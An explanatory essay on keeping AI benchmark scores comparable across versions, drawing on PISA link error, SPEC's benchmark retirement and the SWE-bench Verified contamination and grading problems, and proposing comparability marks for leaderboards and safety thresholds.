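PISA has changed a lot over the years, though rarely as abruptly as an AI benchmark. From 2015 most pupils took it on a computer. The OECD also began to treat unanswered questions at the end of the test as if they had not been asked, instead of marking them wrong, much as a benchmark might change how it scores runs that hit a time limit. OECD policy is to leave earlier results as they are and include the uncertainty these changes add when testing whether a change over time is real.

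That extra uncertainty is the *link error*. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives the standard error of a change as

√(SE_old² + SE_new² + link error²).

SE_old and SE_new are the ordinary standard errors of the two results, which reflect the sample of pupils and the reliability of the test. For comparisons between 2015 and 2018, the link error was 3.93 points in reading, 2.33 in mathematics and 1.51 in science.

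Suppose a country's score rises from 490 to 498 between those two rounds, and each result has a standard error of 2.5.

| Subject | Link error | Standard error of the change | 95% interval for the 8-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the link | 0 | 3.5 | 1.1 to 14.9 |
| Science | 1.51 | 3.8 | 0.5 to 15.5 |
| Mathematics | 2.33 | 4.2 | −0.3 to 16.3 |
| Reading | 3.93 | 5.3 | −2.4 to 18.4 |

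The rise looks clear if the link error is ignored, but in reading, the link error is large enough that there could easily have been no rise. Testing more pupils would hardly help, because a larger sample doesn't reduce the link error. Even if both countrywide averages were known exactly, a change of less than 7.7 points in reading between 2015 and 2018 would not be statistically significant. From 2003 to 2018, for which the link error is 7.77, the threshold is about 15 points.

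Changes of this size matter in practice. England's science score was 516 in 2025. The UK government reports the 13-point rise since 2022 as significant, but not the nine-point rise since 2018. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* confirms that trend comparisons in the 2025 round still include link error. The IEA, which runs other international school surveys, has by contrast based the standard error of a trend only on the standard errors of the two groups of pupils, as in the first row of the table, according to Monseur and Berezner.

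Link error affects only comparisons between rounds. If a faulty link makes every 2018 score five points too high, the gap between girls and boys in 2018 is still right. Comparing two AI systems scored on the same version of a benchmark likewise requires no allowance for link error, even if that version is poorly linked to the previous one.

The OECD's method for estimating the link error would also work for bridge systems. According to the *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), analysts rescale an earlier round's data using the newer statistical model and compare each country's new average with the published one. The link error is the typical size of these differences. For a benchmark, the equivalent is the standard deviation of the bridge systems' score shifts.

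The OECD uses a robust statistic based on medians to stop a few unusual countries from having too much influence, but that choice could be misleading here. For the two builds of MMBench-Live, the ordinary standard deviation of the shifts is 2.0 points, while the robust one is only about 0.4 because it gives Qwen3-VL almost no weight. With six bridge systems, the unusual system's shift may be the most important finding, so a maintainer who uses the robust figure should publish the ordinary one beside it.

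Comparing the share of test-takers above a threshold requires a separate error calculation. The OECD draws 500 random link errors, adds each to the scores of a country's pupils, and recalculates the share who reach a given level. The spread of the 500 results is the link error for that share. It differs between countries because it depends on how many pupils score near the cut-off. Similarly, a small error in converting benchmark scores could greatly change the number of AI systems above a threshold if many score close to it.

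### Four marks

Official statisticians mark breaks in comparability beside the figures themselves. In the tables of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, a small "b" beside a value means the series breaks there, for example because a country has changed its survey. OECD guidance allows PISA scores to be compared from 2000 in reading but only from 2003 in mathematics, because the first full assessment of a subject sets its scale. The OECD also marks results from doubtful samples. The American results for 2025 have an asterisk because too many schools gave incomplete responses, and Chalkbeat reports that the OECD can't rule out bias or tell whether it would raise or lower the scores.

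A break flag warns readers that something has changed, but doesn't tell them what they can still conclude. For benchmarks, four marks would cover most cases:

- *Comparable as published*: both results come from the same version, or from versions whose differences are too small to matter for the claim.
- *Comparable after conversion*: the crosswalk covers systems of this kind and in this range, and the converted score has an interval.
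- *Ordering only*: the evidence shows which system is better but not by how much.
- *Not comparable*: no crosswalk supports the comparison, or nobody has checked.

Each mark applies to a pair of results, because an old score may be comparable with one new score but not with another. In a hypothetical revision, eight bridge systems, all trained before the old version's answers leaked, scored between 35 and 80 on version 1. Their scores dropped by an average of 12 points on version 2, and the standard deviation of the drops was 3 points. The formula above gives an uncertainty of ±7.5 points for a single converted score.

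| Results | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Holly 66 (version 2), Linden 40 (version 2) | Same version | Comparable as published |
| Aspen 60 (version 1), Holly 66 (version 2) | Aspen converts to 48 ± 7.5, so Holly leads by about 18 | Comparable after conversion |
| Juniper 93 (version 1), Linden 40 (version 2) | Juniper is outside the range, but beat a bridge system that scored 80 and then 69 | Ordering only |
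| Hawthorn 74 (version 1), Holly 66 (version 2) | Hawthorn trained on leaked answers | Not comparable |

The published scores for Aspen and Holly differ by only 6 points, so a reader who ignored the revision would greatly underestimate the progress between them. Juniper can be ranked above Linden by way of the bridge system, because Juniper beat the bridge system by 13 points on version 1 and the bridge system beat Linden by 29 on version 2. This argument only works when both margins are much larger than the score gaps between bridge systems that swapped order.

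A comparison marked valid for ranking models may not be valid for judging whether a model passes a threshold. Aspen's interval of 40.5 to 55.5 is enough to rank it behind Holly, but not to determine whether it would have passed 50 on version 2.

### When no crosswalk is defensible

Sometimes the two versions measure different things. When SPEC replaced CPU 2017, its set of processor benchmarks, with CPU 2026, it refused to offer a formula for converting results. SPEC expects machines that are faster on one to be faster on the other, but calls the correlation "far from perfect" because the code, data, rules, calculations and parts of the hardware that the programs stress have all changed. Even programs that appear in both sets have new inputs or newer source code, so they can't be treated as common tasks.

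SPEC's paired results would probably be enough to build a concordance between CPU 2017 and CPU 2026 scores. Starting three months after the announcement of CPU 2026, anyone who submits a CPU 2017 result to SPEC's website must submit a CPU 2026 result too. After six months SPEC accepts no more CPU 2017 results, though people may still publish them elsewhere if they plainly disclose that SPEC has retired the benchmark. A historian of computing might find a concordance useful, but SPEC's refusal to provide one is reasonable for its main purpose, comparing particular machines, because anyone who still has the machine can run the new version. Buyers and auditors of AI systems often can't run an old system on a new benchmark, so a maintainer who follows SPEC's example should at least publish the paired results.

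A leaked old version is a harder case. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty grading. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark), usually tests that rejected correct solutions. A system that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

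The second reason is that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models on each task for up to 15 turns. All three, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

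The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a possible strategic motive, because a leaked benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. The suspicion is fair, but OpenAI also published evidence against its own model. For anyone who wants to correct the old scores, a more important weakness is that the questioning showed that models remember some tasks, but not how many points this adds for each model. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and nobody can tell from these scores how much of that rise was progress. The 31 nearly impossible tasks alone are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

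Some older comparisons on SWE-bench Verified are still useful. OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal at first, and a lead of 40 points over an early system is probably still good evidence of which system is better. The label "ordering only" seems right for such pairs, and "not comparable" seems right for recent leaders a few points apart. A series of scores can therefore need an end date as well as a start date.

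OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others let incomplete work pass. If that estimate is right, a system that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. A crosswalk from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro would therefore have linked two unreliable scales.

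In the last case, a revision has no usable bridge systems because the old version no longer runs or the systems still available are too unlike the retired ones. Stored results on common tasks may still support a smaller series. Suppose 80 of the 110 tasks on the new version also appeared on the old one, with the same harness, limits and grader. The maintainer can then publish every system's score on those 80 tasks alone, without any conversion. If the harness also changed, those scores are not comparable either, and the maintainer has to mark a permanent break in the series.

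### Where the marks must appear

Each row of a data file should contain the benchmark version, because someone who downloads a spreadsheet won't see a note in a changelog. Each converted score should be in a separate column from the published one, with its interval and the name of the crosswalk. The file can also list the marked pairs, or give a rule for working them out. The OECD's *Annex B1. Results for countries and economies* repeats its warnings about doubtful samples under the tables they apply to. It also leaves out the long-run trend for any country with comparable results from two rounds or fewer, which is safer than printing a trend with a warning.

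On a chart, the line should stop where the benchmark version changes. If the maintainer can convert scores between versions, converted points can continue the series as hollow circles with error bars. A leaderboard needs more than symbols, because sorting a column that mixes versions ranks all the scores together regardless of their symbols. The maintainer can prevent this by giving each version its own tab, or by limiting the column to one version and keeping the old published scores on each system's own page.

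SPEC's rules for public use of CPU 2026 results require anyone who compares computers' idle power to also show their maximum power and overall performance "in close proximity". The rules allow estimates of performance if they are clearly marked, but prohibit estimates of energy use. A benchmark maintainer could similarly require anyone who quotes a converted score to include its interval.

Forecasts need particular care because a link error doesn't average out. Suppose a forecaster has the best score for each of six years and converts the first three from an old version. If the conversion makes those three scores 3 points too low, the fitted line is too steep by 0.77 points a year. A link with a standard error of 3 points therefore adds about ±1.5 points a year of uncertainty to the growth rate. Treating the three conversion errors as independent would give only ±1.0. The OECD estimates this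 uncertainty by simulating 2,000 sets of link errors, assuming no real change, and fitting a trend to each. It uses the spread of those trends as the link error for observed trends.

An unmarked invalid comparison could do the most harm when scores are used to judge whether a system has crossed a safety threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to do software engineering tasks as a key part of one risk level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The faults OpenAI later found in the benchmark push scores in opposite directions. Leaked answers make a system look more capable than it is, which may lead to unnecessary precautions, while tests that reject correct solutions can leave a dangerous system below the threshold.

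A policy that relies on a benchmark score should specify the benchmark version and who will reset the threshold after a revision. If the uncertainty interval of a converted score includes the threshold, the developer should run the system on the new version before relying on the result. If the scores are marked "not comparable", the policy should treat the system's position relative to the new threshold as unknown, because an old score below the old threshold is no longer evidence that the system is safe.
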